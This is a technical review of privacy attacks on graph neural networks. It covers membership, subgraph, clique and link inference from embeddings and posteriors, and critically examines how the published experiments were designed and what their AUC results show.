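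| Attack | MDGPT, Cora | MDGPT, PubMed | SAMGPT, Cora | SAMGPT, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the embeddings, trained on shadow data | 69% | 61% | 54% | 49% |
| Distance to cluster centres, with some known members | 61% | 52% | 73% | 55% |
| Similarity to related and unrelated nodes | 82% | 75% | 99.9% | 91% |

The similarity attack compares a node's embedding with those of nodes or copies that training should have pulled closer and those of nodes that training should have pushed away. It did far better than the other attacks, and the cosine similarities it uses don't depend on coordinates. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because this attack also used a shadow model built from the target's weights, which Luo and colleagues had first altered to strengthen the signs of overfitting.

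The similarity attack also suits the models it was tested on, because their training directly rewarded the similarities it measures. Training an ordinary graph classifier draws embeddings together only as a by-product of predicting classes, so the effect may be smaller. Luo and colleagues also adapted GLO-MIA to embeddings by measuring how much the embeddings change when the graph changes. Against MDGPT, it had an accuracy of exactly 50% and an F1 score of 0.667 on Cora and Citeseer, the result of calling every node a member.

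Studies of images also suggest that embeddings can reveal membership. *User-Level Membership Inference Attack against Metric Embedding Learning* (2022) tests whether a model was trained on photographs of a particular person. The embeddings of a person's photographs were closer together when that person was in the training data. The attack uses the average distance of these embeddings from their centre and the average distance between pairs of them, so it needs several photographs of each person. For graphs, the equivalent of one person's photographs might be a family of related compounds.

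Most attacks on image encoders, which output embeddings, also rely on similarity. *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* (2025) reports that the raw embeddings are enough for an attack on some kinds of contrastive learning.

Few studies directly test membership inference on graph classifiers. Wu and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Dai and Lu all attack posteriors or labels. There appears to be no published experiment that measures how well an attacker can use whole-graph embeddings to tell training graphs from other graphs. Such an experiment would also need to attack the posteriors of the same models, to find out whether the embeddings give the attacker any additional information.

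For the larger NCI1 collection, Li and colleagues switched from the model's outputs to its graph embeddings and reported that wrong labels made membership easier to infer. But they used the subgraph attack of Zhang and colleagues, which tests whether a graph contains a given subgraph, not whether the graph was in the training data.

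## Inferring a subgraph from a graph's embedding

The subgraph attack that Li and colleagues ran on NCI1 comes from Zhang and colleagues (USENIX Security 2022). The attacker has the embedding of a graph they have never seen and tries to infer whether that graph contains a smaller candidate graph. Li and colleagues use the attack to measure how much a model reveals about its training data. Zhang and colleagues' experiments can't support that use, because the target model had not trained on any of the graphs they attacked.

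### How the attack works

Besides the embedding, the attacker needs a collection of similar graphs, such as a public database of molecules. The attacker must also be able to submit graphs to the target model and receive their embeddings, but doesn't need the model's weights.

The main difficulty is that the attacker has to compare a graph with a vector. Zhang and colleagues solve this by building a second GNN, the extractor, into the attack model. The extractor turns the candidate subgraph into a vector of the same length as the target model's embeddings, 192 numbers by default. The attacker trains the attack model on the auxiliary collection as follows.

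1. The attacker submits an auxiliary graph to the target model and receives its embedding.
2. The attacker samples a piece of the same graph. The embedding and this piece form a positive pair.
3. The attacker samples a piece of a different auxiliary graph in the same way. The embedding and this piece form a negative pair.
4. The extractor turns each piece into a vector, and the attack model subtracts that vector from the embedding, entry by entry.
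5. A small neural network classifies each difference as positive or negative. Its errors adjust its own weights and the extractor's at the same time.

To attack a real embedding, the attacker runs the candidate subgraph through the trained extractor, subtracts the result from the embedding, and feeds the difference to the classifier, which predicts whether the graph contains the subgraph.

Zhang and colleagues drew the subgraphs using snowball, random-walk and forest-fire sampling. A random walk moves from node to node along edges until it has collected enough nodes. Forest-fire sampling starts at one node and "burns" some of its edges, and each node at the far end of a burnt edge may then burn edges of its own. The sampling ratio, r, is the share of a graph's nodes included in the subgraph, and it ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. They excluded very small subgraphs such as triangles because almost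 every graph contains them.

### How well it worked

The experiments used two protein datasets (DD and ENZYMES) and three molecule datasets (AIDS, NCI1 and OVCAR-8H). Every target model had three GraphSAGE layers, followed by mean pooling (MeanPool) or one of two hierarchical methods. DiffPool uses another GNN to merge nodes into clusters until about 6% of the original number remain, then averages those. MinCutPool also merges nodes and then averages, but it stops at a quarter of the original number and has a penalty that discourages separating closely connected nodes.

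The table gives the AUC for random-walk pieces that hold 80% of a graph's nodes.

| Collection | Average nodes per graph | MeanPool | DiffPool | MinCutPool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 284 | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.875 |
| ENZYMES | 33 | 0.978 | 0.879 | 0.877 |
| NCI1 | 30 | 0.974 | 0.718 | 0.848 |
| OVCAR-8H | 47 | 0.958 | 0.892 | 0.750 |

With forest-fire sampling, the AUC on DD with MeanPool was 0.982. MeanPool was the easiest method to attack in most settings, which is surprising because it is the crudest. Zhang and colleagues suspect that DiffPool and MinCutPool break up the graph during pooling, so the model never processes the subgraph as a whole. A simpler explanation is that the average of a graph's nodes should resemble the average of most of those nodes. In a separate attack, Zhang and colleagues used embeddings to estimate properties such as a graph's number of nodes, and MeanPool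 was usually the hardest method to attack.

To test whether the extractor was necessary, Zhang and colleagues compared the full attack with a baseline that gets the candidate subgraph's embedding from the target model and trains only the classifier. The baseline did nearly as well on large subgraphs but failed on small ones. On DD with MeanPool, forest-fire sampling and a ratio of 0.2, the full attack had an AUC of 0.821 and the baseline 0.515, hardly better than guessing.

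They also tried two alternatives to subtraction, joining the two vectors end to end (concatenation) and reducing them to a single number, the distance between them. The table shows the AUC with DiffPool and random walks.

| Collection | Difference, r = 0.8 | Difference, r = 0.4 | Difference, r = 0.2 | Distance, r = 0.8 | Concatenation, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
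| ENZYMES | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| AIDS | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| NCI1 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| OVCAR-8H | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

Concatenation discards no information, so a neural network could in principle learn to do the subtraction itself. It probably fails because every embedding occurs in one positive and one negative pair, so neither the embedding nor the subgraph predicts the label on its own. The network has to learn to compare the first entry with the 193rd, the second with the 194th and so on, and on DD it has only about 350 graphs to learn this from.

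The attack also worked when the attacker's knowledge was imperfect. With DiffPool and a ratio of 0.8, using different sampling methods to train and test the attack made little difference: the AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.92 on DD and ENZYMES. When the extractor used a different pooling method from the target model, the lowest AUC was 0.773. Attacks trained on one collection of molecules also worked on another. Replacing the node features with each node's number of neighbours had little effect in most settings, so the attack doesn't depend on knowing the atoms' types.

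All these results are AUCs measured on equal numbers of positive and negative pairs. An attacker who screens thousands of structures against one embedding would expect nearly all of them to be absent, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many true subgraphs the attack finds at a low false positive rate.

### Why a piece resembles its own graph

A short calculation shows why mean pooling reveals so much. It assumes that the node embeddings are independent random vectors with the same mean and a total variance of 1, that extracting a subgraph leaves its nodes' embeddings unchanged, and that the attacker can compute those embeddings exactly as the target model does. Real graphs break all of these assumptions to some degree.

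The graph has n nodes and the candidate has rn. The graph's embedding is an average of n vectors, so its variance is 1/n. The candidate's embedding is an average of rn vectors, with variance 1/(rn). If the candidate comes from another graph, the two averages are independent and their variances add up:

expected squared distance, foreign piece = 1/(rn) + 1/n

If the candidate is part of the graph, its nodes count towards both averages. This gives the averages a covariance of 1/n, and the distance shrinks by twice that amount:

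expected squared distance, true piece = 1/(rn) + 1/n − 2/n = 1/(rn) − 1/n

Dividing the first expression by the second gives (1 + r)/(1 − r), which doesn't depend on n. The table shows the values for a graph of 100 nodes.

| Sampling ratio r | True piece | Foreign piece | Foreign ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 0.0067 | 0.0267 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.0150 | 0.0350 | 2.3 |
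| 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.0600 | 1.5 |

In squared distance, a foreign piece with 80% as many nodes as the graph is thus nine times as far away as a true one, but a foreign piece with 20% as many is only one and a half times as far. This fits the results of the baseline attack, which did well on large pieces and failed on small ones.

The calculation also suggests why distance alone is unreliable when graphs vary in size. A true 16-node piece of a 20-node graph has an expected squared distance of 0.0125, while a foreign 240-node piece compared with a 300-node graph has 0.0075. Any single threshold that accepts the true piece would therefore also accept the foreign one.

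The calculation doesn't depend on how the model got its weights, so even a GNN with random weights would embed a graph near its own subgraphs, as long as it gave different nodes different embeddings.

### Which graphs the attack was tested on

The experiments of Zhang and colleagues support this. They divided each collection into three separate parts, training the target model on 40% of the graphs, training the attack model on another 30%, and attacking the remaining 30%. On DD, that is about 470 graphs for the target model and about 350 for each of the other parts.

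Every graph under attack was therefore a non-member. An attack that detected only training membership would have had an AUC of 0.5. The AUC of 0.982 measures how well the attack separates pieces of a graph from pieces of other graphs when the model has trained on none of them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as their aim and don't claim to infer membership.

In *All Your GNN Models And Data Belong To Me*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Zhang, Shen and Benameur give the attacker "embeddings of graphs (from training data)". This is realistic, because an owner might well publish a plot of the embeddings of its training graphs. Anyone who knew where those embeddings came from could then learn something about the training data by testing for subgraphs. But that attacker would already know that the graph is a member, so the attack would reveal only what the graph contains. The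 published experiments also do not show whether the attack would work better or worse on training graphs.

The same gap between aim and test appears in newer work on reconstructing whole graphs. In *Rethinking Generative Reconstruction Attacks against Graph Neural Network Models*, Keji and Dibbo (2026) aimed to recover a target model's training graphs from its predictions or embeddings. Their attack trains a generator to produce graphs that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They split each of NCI1, AIDS and PROTEINS in half, trained the target model on one half, and trained and tested the attack on the other. The results therefore don't show how much of the target model's training graphs the attack would recover.

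Reviews of reconstruction attacks classify the subgraph attack more accurately. *Beyond Homophily* (2026) lists it among attacks on released embeddings that recover a graph's statistics, its subgraphs or the full graph. In *Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the term membership inference only for deciding whether a record belonged to a training set, and treat recovering information about an input from an exposed embedding as a different kind of attack.

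### Exact containment or common origin

Even as a test for containment, the attack may be less precise than it appears. It is trained on pieces of the same graph as the embedding and pieces of another graph chosen at random. A model can separate these by detecting that a piece and an embedding come from the same source, without being able to determine whether the graph contains that exact structure. For example, a carbon-rich fragment matches the embedding of a carbon-rich molecule better than that of a nitrogen-rich molecule, even if neither molecule contains the fragment.

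The calculation above can be extended to show how strong this effect might be. Suppose that graphs also differ in their average node, with a variance of 0.1 between graphs, compared with 1 between the nodes of a single graph. A true piece shares its graph's average, so its expected squared distance doesn't change, while that of a foreign piece grows by 0.2, twice the variance between graphs. For a graph of 100 nodes and a ratio of 0.2, the expected squared distance is now 0.04 for a true piece and 0.26 for a foreign one, which makes it easy to tell whether a small piece came from the graph. But if a foreign piece comes from a graph with the same average node, its expected squared distance is still 0.06, and an attack trained to separate 0.04 from 0.26 will accept it as a true piece.

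The published results fit this version better than the simple one. In the simple version, the AUC depends on the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. If the embeddings are normally distributed with equal variance in each direction, two directions give an AUC of (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio. That is 0.9 at a ratio of 0.8 and 0.6 at 0.2. Four directions give 0.97 and 0.65. The real attack on DD with MeanPool had AUCs of 0.982 and 0.821, so it lost much less on small pieces than expected from the shared nodes alone. The AUC fell even less with DiffPool, although the calculation doesn't strictly apply to it. The trained extractor could exploit differences between graphs by learning to predict the whole graph's likely embedding from a small piece, which may be why it beats the baseline by so much at low ratios.

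The clearest evidence comes from the AIDS dataset. Its molecules have 15.7 atoms on average, so a subgraph with a ratio of 0.2 has about three. Many molecules contain the same chains of three atoms, such as two carbons and an oxygen, and Zhang and colleagues meant to exclude small subgraphs of this kind. Yet the AUC was 0.76, almost the same as for subgraphs of twelve or thirteen atoms (0.78).

Many of the three-atom negative pairs were probably mislabelled. Zhang and colleagues assumed that a piece of one graph was "unlikely to be contained" in another because the pieces are a major part of a graph, but they did not check. If a share q of the negative pieces do occur in the target graph, even a perfect test for containment can't tell them from positives, and its AUC is at most 1 − q/2. So if more than about 48% of the three-atom negatives were really present, the attack must have used something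 other than containment to reach 0.76. Nobody has published the count, although it would be easy to make. Searching for a subgraph can be very slow on large graphs, but chemists routinely search molecules of this size for substructures.

The attack cannot tell some candidates apart. Suppose the node features record only the type of atom, and take any connected piece made of two or more carbon atoms. GraphSAGE averages the embeddings of each atom's neighbours, which are all identical here, so every atom still has the same embedding after three layers. Mean pooling then returns that same embedding. A ring of six carbons, a chain of six and a branched cluster of ten therefore all get the same vector, and the attack must give the same answer for each, even if the target molecule contains only one of them. Using each atom's number of neighbours as a feature separates the ring from the chain, but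 not a ring of five from a ring of six.

The size of the pieces could be another clue unrelated to exact containment. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether the number of nodes in a negative piece depends on the target graph or on the graph it comes from. If it depends on the graph it comes from, negative pieces often have the wrong size for the target, while positive pieces never do. The attack could then reject many negatives by comparing sizes, because the embedding can reveal the target's size. On DD with DiffPool, the attack on graph properties determined whether a graph fell in the upper or lower half of the size range with 90% accuracy, against 54% for a guess based on the average of the auxiliary graphs. Size can't be the main explanation for MeanPool, whose embeddings often revealed little about it, but it may explain some of the results for the other methods.

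Harder negatives would show whether the attack detects containment. An experimenter could take a true piece and change one atom or move one bond, or take a piece of a close chemical relative and confirm with a substructure search that the target lacks it. If the AUC stayed high, the attack would be detecting containment, but if it fell to near 0.5, the attack would only be matching a fragment to a likely source. Such matching could still harm a drug company by revealing which family of compounds a molecule belongs to, but it would not let a competitor confirm a specific structure, which is the use that Zhang and colleagues describe.

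### Noisy labels and the word "membership"

Li and colleagues mainly studied how to train graph classifiers when some labels are wrong, and they used existing attacks to measure whether wrong labels also harm privacy. They trained the target model on half of each dataset and gave the attacker the other half as shadow data. For MUTAG, they used the output-based attacks described earlier, and the loss-based attack was already effective at low rates of label noise.

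On NCI1 the model did not fit the wrong labels, so they considered output attacks unsuitable and used the subgraph attack instead. They ran the attack with DiffPool, random walks and a sampling ratio of 0.4, varied the share of wrong labels from 0 to 50%, and tried all three ways of combining the vectors. The attack became more accurate as the share of wrong labels rose and worked best with differences and distances.

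Zhang and colleagues had tested the same combination of collection, pooling method, sampling method and ratio with clean labels, and it was one of their weakest. The AUC was 0.64 with differences, 0.51 with distances and 0.50 with concatenation. Li and colleagues' attack therefore had a lot of room to improve on these results, and even a modest gain would stand out.

Li and colleagues also give the attack a different name and purpose. They call it a white-box subgraph membership inference attack, while Zhang and colleagues regard the same access to embeddings as black-box. They describe its purpose as finding out "whether the subgraph is in the original training graph dataset". The change in purpose may have come from the symbol G_T. Zhang and colleagues use it for the target graph, the one graph whose embedding the attacker holds, but Li and colleagues use it for the "target training set"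 when they introduce the attack.

The answer to one of these questions often doesn't settle the other. A piece of an NCI1 compound with a ratio of 0.4 has about 12 atoms. It may well occur in some training compound even if the compound it came from was not in the training set, since chemical collections contain many closely related compounds. The embedding also describes only one graph, so an attacker searching a whole training set for a subgraph would need the embedding of every training graph.

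Li and colleagues show the same confusion when they attribute the attack's success to differences between the embeddings of training and test graphs. The attack never compares a training graph with a test graph. The subtraction in step 4 involves one graph and one candidate piece, and neither has to be a training graph.

### What the noise result can show

Li and colleagues also suggest why the embeddings remain informative when the labels are wrong. The embedding comes from the encoder (the message-passing and pooling layers), and the output comes from the classifier on top of it. They argue that the classifier's final step, which converts scores into probabilities that sum to 1, is sensitive to wrong labels because raising the probability of a wrong class lowers that of the right one. Wrong labels should therefore distort the output more than the embedding.

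They tested this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same data on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared the layers of a model trained on clean labels with those of models trained on noisy ones. The similarity fell with each layer through to the output.

That is good evidence that wrong labels disturb the embeddings less than the outputs, which may explain why the subgraph attack still works with wrong labels. It doesn't explain why the attack improves, because if the embeddings barely changed, the attack should perform about as well as with clean labels.

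The improvement must come from a change in the embeddings, and at least two kinds are possible. One is memorisation, where the encoder stores details of individual training graphs to fit their wrong labels. This is the explanation that would matter for membership, but it doesn't account well for the NCI1 result, because the model failed to fit the wrong labels there.

The other possible explanation, which no one has tested directly, does not involve memorisation. Training on correct labels makes an encoder give graphs of the same class more similar embeddings, which removes some of the differences between individual graphs. Wrong labels weaken this effect, so graphs of the same class may remain more distinct. In the extended calculation, this would raise the variance between graphs and move foreign pieces further away, which makes the attack easier. It would also fit Li and colleagues' finding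 that training same-class graphs to have similar embeddings weakens the attack. If this explanation is right, wrong labels should help the attack just as much on graphs the model was not trained on.

The NCI1 experiment doesn't show whether a rise in accuracy comes from memorisation or from more distinct embeddings. Li and colleagues follow the method of Zhang and colleagues, but do not describe how they chose positive and negative pairs, or whether the embeddings under attack belonged to training graphs. If all of them did, either explanation could hold. If none did, the model can't have memorised those graphs. If the positive pieces came from training graphs and the negative ones from other graphs, the pairs would differ in two ways, and a high score could reflect either.

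At most, the result shows that wrong labels made it easier to match pieces of compounds to embeddings in this setup. This weakens privacy for an owner who shares embeddings, but it isn't evidence that wrong labels make membership easier to infer on NCI1.

### The missing control

A fairly small experiment could distinguish between the explanations by testing the attack on graphs the model trained on and graphs it did not. NCI1 could be split into three parts of 1,370 compounds, A, B and C. One model trains on A and another on B, with the same architecture and the same share of wrong labels. The experimenter uses C to train a separate subgraph attack against each model, then tests both attacks on the same pairs of graphs and pieces from A and B, using a substructure search to confirm that the negative pieces are absent.

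Every compound in A and B is then a training graph for one model and an unseen graph for the other. The graph and the piece are the same in both cases, so the compound's chemistry can't explain a consistent difference between the scores, and the difference must come from training on the compound.

Suppose a subgraph inference attack's AUC rose from 0.64 with clean labels to 0.80 with 30% wrong labels. If the AUC was 0.80 on both trained and unseen graphs, the noise would have made all embeddings more revealing, and the attack's success would not indicate which graphs were in the training set. If the AUC was 0.80 on trained graphs but 0.64 on unseen ones, the model would have memorised something about its training graphs. Running the same attack on an untrained GNN with random weights would show how much of the 0.64 comes from the architecture alone.

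Evidence from other settings suggests the difference would be small for an ordinary model. Luo and colleagues concluded that the embeddings of their pretrained node encoders mainly reflect a node's features and neighbourhood rather than whether the node was in the training data. But whole-graph embeddings from classifiers may behave differently, particularly when a small training set and many wrong labels force the model to memorise.

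Even a clear difference would not amount to a membership attack. An attacker can't observe an AUC for a single graph, and a confident prediction that a graph contains some piece could mean either that the model trained on the graph or that the piece is large. The attacker would have to compare the score with what is normal for an unseen graph and a piece of that size. Someone who already has the whole graph could do this by cutting pieces from it and measuring whether their embeddings are unusually close to that of the whole graph.

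*When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* describes EncoderMI, an attack on image models that works on much the same principle. It makes altered copies of an image, measures the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and trains a classifier on the differences between members and non-members. Unlike the subgraph attack, it learns from examples of both groups, so its accuracy does measure how well it infers membership.

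For encoders trained by contrastive learning, the two questions could be nearly the same, because one common way to make an altered copy of a graph is to sample a subgraph from it. Training then reduces the distance between each training graph and its subgraphs, which is the distance the subgraph attack exploits. If that reduction carries over only partly to unseen graphs, an unusually small distance would be a sign of membership. The A and B experiment would detect this, and contrastive encoders would be the natural ones to test first.

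## Inferring cliques and paths among known nodes

Zhang and colleagues' attacker holds the embedding of an unknown graph and wants to learn what the graph contains. Wang and Wang study attacks on a transductive node classifier, where the attacker already knows which nodes were in the training graph and wants to learn how they connect. The attacker picks k of these nodes and tries to infer whether they form a clique, a path or neither.

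Wang and Wang give the example of a dating network in which an edge means a romantic relationship. If A, B and C form a path with B in the middle, B is involved with both A and C and may not want either to know about the other. Wang and Wang also suggest that a path among employees of rival companies could raise suspicion.

### The three answers

The attack gives each set of k nodes one of three labels:

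- **Label 0:** the nodes form neither structure.
- **Label 1:** all k nodes together form a clique, called a k-clique.
- **Label 2:** the nodes don't form a clique but contain a (k−1)-hop path, a chain of k−1 edges that visits each node once.

This is the numbering in the paper's formal definition, which the experiments follow. The paper's introduction numbers the labels differently.

With three nodes, the label depends only on the number of edges. Three edges make a clique, two make a path, and a group with one or none is labeled a non-member.

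The labels are less clear for four nodes, which can be connected in eleven ways if we ignore which node is which. Besides the clique and the bare chain, three of these structures contain a path through all four nodes: the square, the triangle with a fourth node attached, and the clique with one edge missing. Under the definition, these three should get label 2. But Wang and Wang count nine non-member structures, which leaves only the clique and the bare chain as members, and explain that they consider only paths without loops. The four-node experiments therefore seem to treat a clique with one missing edge as a non-member.

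### From posteriors to nine numbers

The attacker can see the model's outputs and has a shadow graph, possibly from another domain, whose edges are known. The attack relies on message passing, which tends to make the posteriors of linked nodes similar.

1. The attacker trains a shadow GNN on a sample of the shadow graph, aiming for performance close to the target's. Wang and Wang found that extra shadow models made no difference, so they used one.
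2. The attacker draws equal numbers of cliques, paths and other node sets from the shadow graph.
3. For each set, the attacker obtains the k posteriors from the shadow model and compares every pair of them using three measures: dot product, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance.
4. The attacker sorts the values for each measure and joins the three sorted lists into one vector.
5. A small neural network learns to predict the label from this vector.
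6. The attacker computes the same vector from the target model's posteriors for the k nodes of interest and passes it to the network.

Three nodes form three pairs and give nine numbers, while four nodes form six pairs and give eighteen. Suppose three nodes have the posteriors (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). In ascending order, the dot products are 0.34, 0.38 and 0.74, the cosine similarities are 0.49, 0.61 and 0.99, and the distances are 0.14, 0.71 and 0.85. Only one pair is very similar, which suggests a single edge and therefore label 0.

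Sorting makes the result independent of the order in which the attacker lists the nodes. The vector's length also doesn't depend on the target's number of classes, so an attack trained on a graph with 18 classes can run against a model with two.

### How well it worked

Wang and Wang attacked two-layer GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT models on the Citeseer citation network and two social networks, Lastfm and Google+. The table gives results for GCN. "Joined posteriors" is a simpler attack that concatenates the raw posteriors and passes them to the classifier without computing similarities.

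| Graph | Edges | AUC, 3 nodes | AUC, joined posteriors, 3 nodes | AUC, shadow graph from another dataset, 3 nodes | TPR at 1% FPR, 3 nodes | AUC, 4 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 4,732 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Lastfm | 27,806 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Google+ | 119,582 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67–0.68 | 0.12 | 0.74 |

The attack's highest AUC was 0.89. Wang and Wang reached 0.83 with a shadow graph from another domain, using Lastfm to attack a model trained on Citeseer. The attack still worked when the shadow and target models were different kinds of GNN, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.83 for three nodes.

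Its lead over joined posteriors is usually only 0.01 to 0.05. A majority vote of three classifiers, each using one similarity measure, also came close. The main practical benefit of the similarities is that they transfer between graphs with different numbers of classes, which joined posteriors can't do.

The attack's accuracy differed a lot between the three classes. The next table shows the share of each class that it labelled correctly, across the three GNNs on Lastfm and Google+. Random guessing would get 0.33.

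| True structure | Three nodes | Four nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Clique | 0.52–0.68 | 0.60–0.82 |
| Path | 0.35–0.50 | 0.42–0.62 |
| Neither | 0.53–0.79 | 0.35–0.42 |

For three nodes, paths like the one in the dating example were the hardest to infer, and in several cases the attack was barely better than guessing. Wang and Wang suggest that when two of three nodes have an edge, the third tends to look similar to both. A path also has more edges than one of the other two answers and fewer than the other, so the attack can err in either direction. Label 2 also doesn't identify the middle node, which is the secret in the dating example.

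With four nodes, the non-members were the hardest to classify. Wang and Wang point out that some of them have as many edges as a path. A path, a star, and a triangle with a separate fourth node all have three edges, so each tends to produce three similar pairs and three less similar ones. The sorted lists don't record which pairs share a node, so the classifier has to rely on finer differences. For example, every unlinked pair in a star is two steps apart, while the two ends of a path may be three steps apart.

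Larger sets were harder to classify. Balanced accuracy, the average of the three class accuracies, was 0.48 to 0.54 for six nodes and 0.44 to 0.49 for ten, still above the 0.33 expected from random guessing. Cliques were easier to recognise among well-connected nodes than among peripheral ones, but paths were not. On Lastfm, attack accuracy against GCN and GraphSAGE rose as the models went from one layer to three and then levelled off, as one would expect if the signal comes from message passing.

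The tests contain equal numbers of cliques, paths and non-members, but in a whole graph almost all sets of nodes are non-members. Citeseer has about 6 billion sets of three nodes, of which Wang and Wang count 1,547 triangles and 27,174 two-hop paths. An attack that found 40% of these with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 11,500 real structures and 60 million false ones. The actual false positive rate would be lower, because half the non-members in the test have one edge, while almost all random sets of three nodes have none and are easier to reject. But even at a rate of 0.01%, only about 2% of the flagged sets would be real. The attack is therefore mainly useful to someone who already suspects that particular people are connected.

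### Predicting one link at a time

An attacker could instead predict each link separately and infer the structure from those predictions. *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia et al., 2020) introduced attacks that predict individual links. The simplest compares the posteriors of two nodes and predicts a link if they are similar enough. It had an AUC of 0.959 on Citeseer but only 0.635 on the protein collection ENZYMES.

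Small errors add up when the attacker must predict every link correctly. Suppose the attacker predicts each link correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. The attacker then gets all three links of a triangle right 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time, and all six links of a 4-clique right 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the time. For a 10-clique, which has 45 links, the chance is under 1%.

Wang and Wang tested this approach as a baseline. It takes each link's probability from the link attack, multiplies the probabilities to score every possible arrangement of edges, and chooses the highest-scoring arrangement. Because the score is a product, that arrangement always consists of the links with a probability above one half, so the baseline is equivalent to predicting each link separately. Its balanced accuracy for three nodes was 0.25 to 0.37, while their own attack reached 0.52 to 0.75. They attribute the difference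 to accumulated uncertainty.

Accumulated errors can't be the full explanation. If every link prediction were independently right 90% of the time, the baseline would correctly label 73% of cliques, 75% of paths and 90% of non-members, which often remain non-members after one wrong prediction. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.79, better than any result of Wang and Wang's attack on posteriors. A score near 0.33 is what one would get by tossing a coin for each link or predicting that every pair has one, so the link attack must have worked very badly on these node sets.

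A likely reason is that the unlinked pairs in this test are unusually hard. He, Jia and colleagues tested their attack on random unlinked pairs, which are mostly far apart in the graph. The two ends of a two-hop path share a neighbour, so their posteriors may be almost as similar as those of linked nodes. A cutoff that works for random pairs would then label the two ends as linked and mistake the path for a clique. Wang and Wang's classifier is trained on examples of paths and cliques, so it can fit its cutoffs to this distinction, and it doesn't have to classify each link separately.

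The problem disappears when link predictions are good enough. Fu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks*, tried to rebuild every edge within 100-node pieces of three graphs from a GCN's posteriors. Their attacker knows the number of edges and picks that many of the highest-scoring pairs. They measured success as the number of edges common to the real and rebuilt graphs, divided by the number of edges in either. With similarity scores this was 17% to 28%, meaning that 28% to 44% of the chosen pairs were real edges. With influence scores it was 100% on all three graphs.

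An influence attack alters one node's features or connections and measures how much the output for another node changes. In a GNN, this comes close to observing messages pass along the edges. But the attacker must be able to change the graph the model runs on, whereas Wang and Wang's attacker only needs to read posteriors.

### Embeddings and exact structure

Wang and Wang also tested an attacker who sees node embeddings. The method is the same, except that the attacker computes similarities between embeddings instead of posteriors. None of the three measures depends on the order of the entries, so shadow and target embeddings remain comparable. The table compares balanced accuracy for GCN.

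| Graph | Posteriors, 3 nodes | Embeddings, 3 nodes | Posteriors, 4 nodes | Embeddings, 4 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Lastfm | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Google+ | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Embeddings improved the attack by 0.02 to 0.08 in five of the six comparisons, and by 0.21 for three nodes on Google+. Google+ has only two classes, so a posterior is effectively a single number and an embedding can add much more information. That doesn't explain why the gain for four nodes there was so small. Part of the improvement may also come from the training method, since the embedding attack in this test used no shadow model and learned from the target's own embeddings. When the attacker needed a shadow model, embeddings sometimes did worse than posteriors, for instance when a GAT was the shadow model for a GraphSAGE target on Citeseer.

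In another extension, the attacker tries to recover the exact edges, which would identify the person in the middle of a path. A classifier first predicts how many edges the k nodes have, from 0 to k(k−1)/2. The attacker then assigns that many edges to the pairs with the most similar posteriors. Accuracy was 0.36 to 0.44 for three nodes and 0.18 to 0.26 for four.

Wang and Wang call these figures significantly better than random guessing, but the margin is modest. If the test sets contain equal numbers of each edge count, always answering "no edges" would be right 25% of the time for three nodes and 14% for four. An attacker trying to expose B in the dating example would still be wrong more often than right.

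### Whether the similarity comes from training

The posteriors of linked nodes could be similar for at least three reasons. The model may have learned something about the link during training and retained it in its weights. The other two reasons don't depend on the weights retaining anything about the link. The link may be in the graph the model uses to answer queries, so that the two nodes exchange messages, or the nodes may be alike anyway, since people connect with similar people and papers cite papers on the same subject.

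D'Angelo, Gullo and colleagues (2026) provide a useful test in *Lethe*, although they built it to study edge unlearning, the removal of a link's influence from a trained model. They deleted 5% of the edges from several graphs and compared a GCN trained on the full graph with one retrained without those edges. They queried both models on the graph without the deleted edges, because leaving an edge in the query would inflate the score regardless of what the model had learned. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing the deleted edges from random unlinked pairs by posterior similarity.

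| Graph | Trained with the edges | Retrained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Photos | 0.639 | 0.635 |
| Amazon Computers | 0.525 | 0.587 |
| DBLP | 0.733 | 0.729 |
| Flickr | 0.746 | 0.765 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.833 | 0.833 |

The attack did about as well against a model that had never seen the edges, and on Computers it did better, which means that in these experiments the similarity came almost entirely from sources other than training on the link. On Photos, the AUC against the original model fell from 0.639 to 0.518 when the queries included no edges, so much of the similarity seems to come from the surrounding edges left in the graph.

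The deleted edges in the table had many alternative routes around them, and deleting such edges changes a model least. D'Angelo and colleagues also tested edges with few alternative routes, using an influence attack. On DBLP, the attack's AUC was 0.748 against the original model and 0.749 against the retrained one.

On six of their eight datasets, He, Jia and colleagues predicted links better by comparing the nodes' own features, which doesn't require a model, than by comparing the target model's posteriors. In *LinkThief*, Yuxing Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that similarity attacks miss links between nodes with dissimilar posteriors. However, *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports that posteriors helped to find surprising links that ordinary link prediction, based on node attributes and graph structure, had missed.

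Wang and Wang didn't separate these sources. Their target model computes its posteriors on the full training graph, so a clique's edges are present both in training and when the model answers a query. An experimenter could separate the two by deleting the edges of some cliques, retraining the model, and attacking both the original and retrained models with those edges left out of the queries. Judging by D'Angelo and colleagues' results, the attack would probably do about equally well against both.

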